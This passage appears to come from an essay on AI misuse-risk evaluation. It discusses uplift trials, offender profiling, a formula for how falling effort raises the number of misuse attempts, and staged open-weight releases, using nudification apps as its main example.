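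Researchers can't ask volunteers to build weapons, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing whether results on one harmless task predict results on similar ones before relying on it as a substitute. They also suggest using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running a new trial when the predicted uplift is worrying. This would help trials keep up with new models. But the method would predict only ability, so it would not have predicted how many people would use an undressing app.

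Zhang proposes that, before testing, developers profile the offender they have in mind by technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. Zhang designed the profile for cyberattacks and weapons, but it would have been useful for nudification as well. A profile of a teenager with a phone, no editing skills, almost no money and five minutes to spare would have shown why Photoshop was the wrong comparison. However, the profile leaves out how many such people exist and what would tempt them to start.

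To fill that gap, Righetti suggests a formal link between the chance of success and the share of people who try. Economists often describe this kind of response with an elasticity, and a simple version for effort would be:

Attempts after = attempts before × (effort before ÷ effort after)ᵉ

If the effort falls by 90 per cent and *e* is 0, the number of attempts stays the same, as Clymer and colleagues assume. If *e* is 0.5, attempts roughly triple, and if *e* is 1, they increase tenfold. A single value of *e* is unlikely to hold from months of work down to a few seconds, but including it would at least make the assumption explicit. Researchers could estimate *e* for fake nudes from events such as Minnesota's temporary ban, and for fraud from the arrival of new tools. For biological weapons, they would have to rely on expert judgement and report a wide range.

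Developers could also learn about attempts from a staged release, which Kamachee and colleagues recommend for open-weight models. The developer first runs the model on its own servers, then lets users retrain it there, and publishes the weights only after studying how people have used it. This would let the developer count how many people try to misuse the model while there is still time to change the release plans. The count would probably be too low, because people who want to make illegal images have good reason to wait for a version they can run privately.
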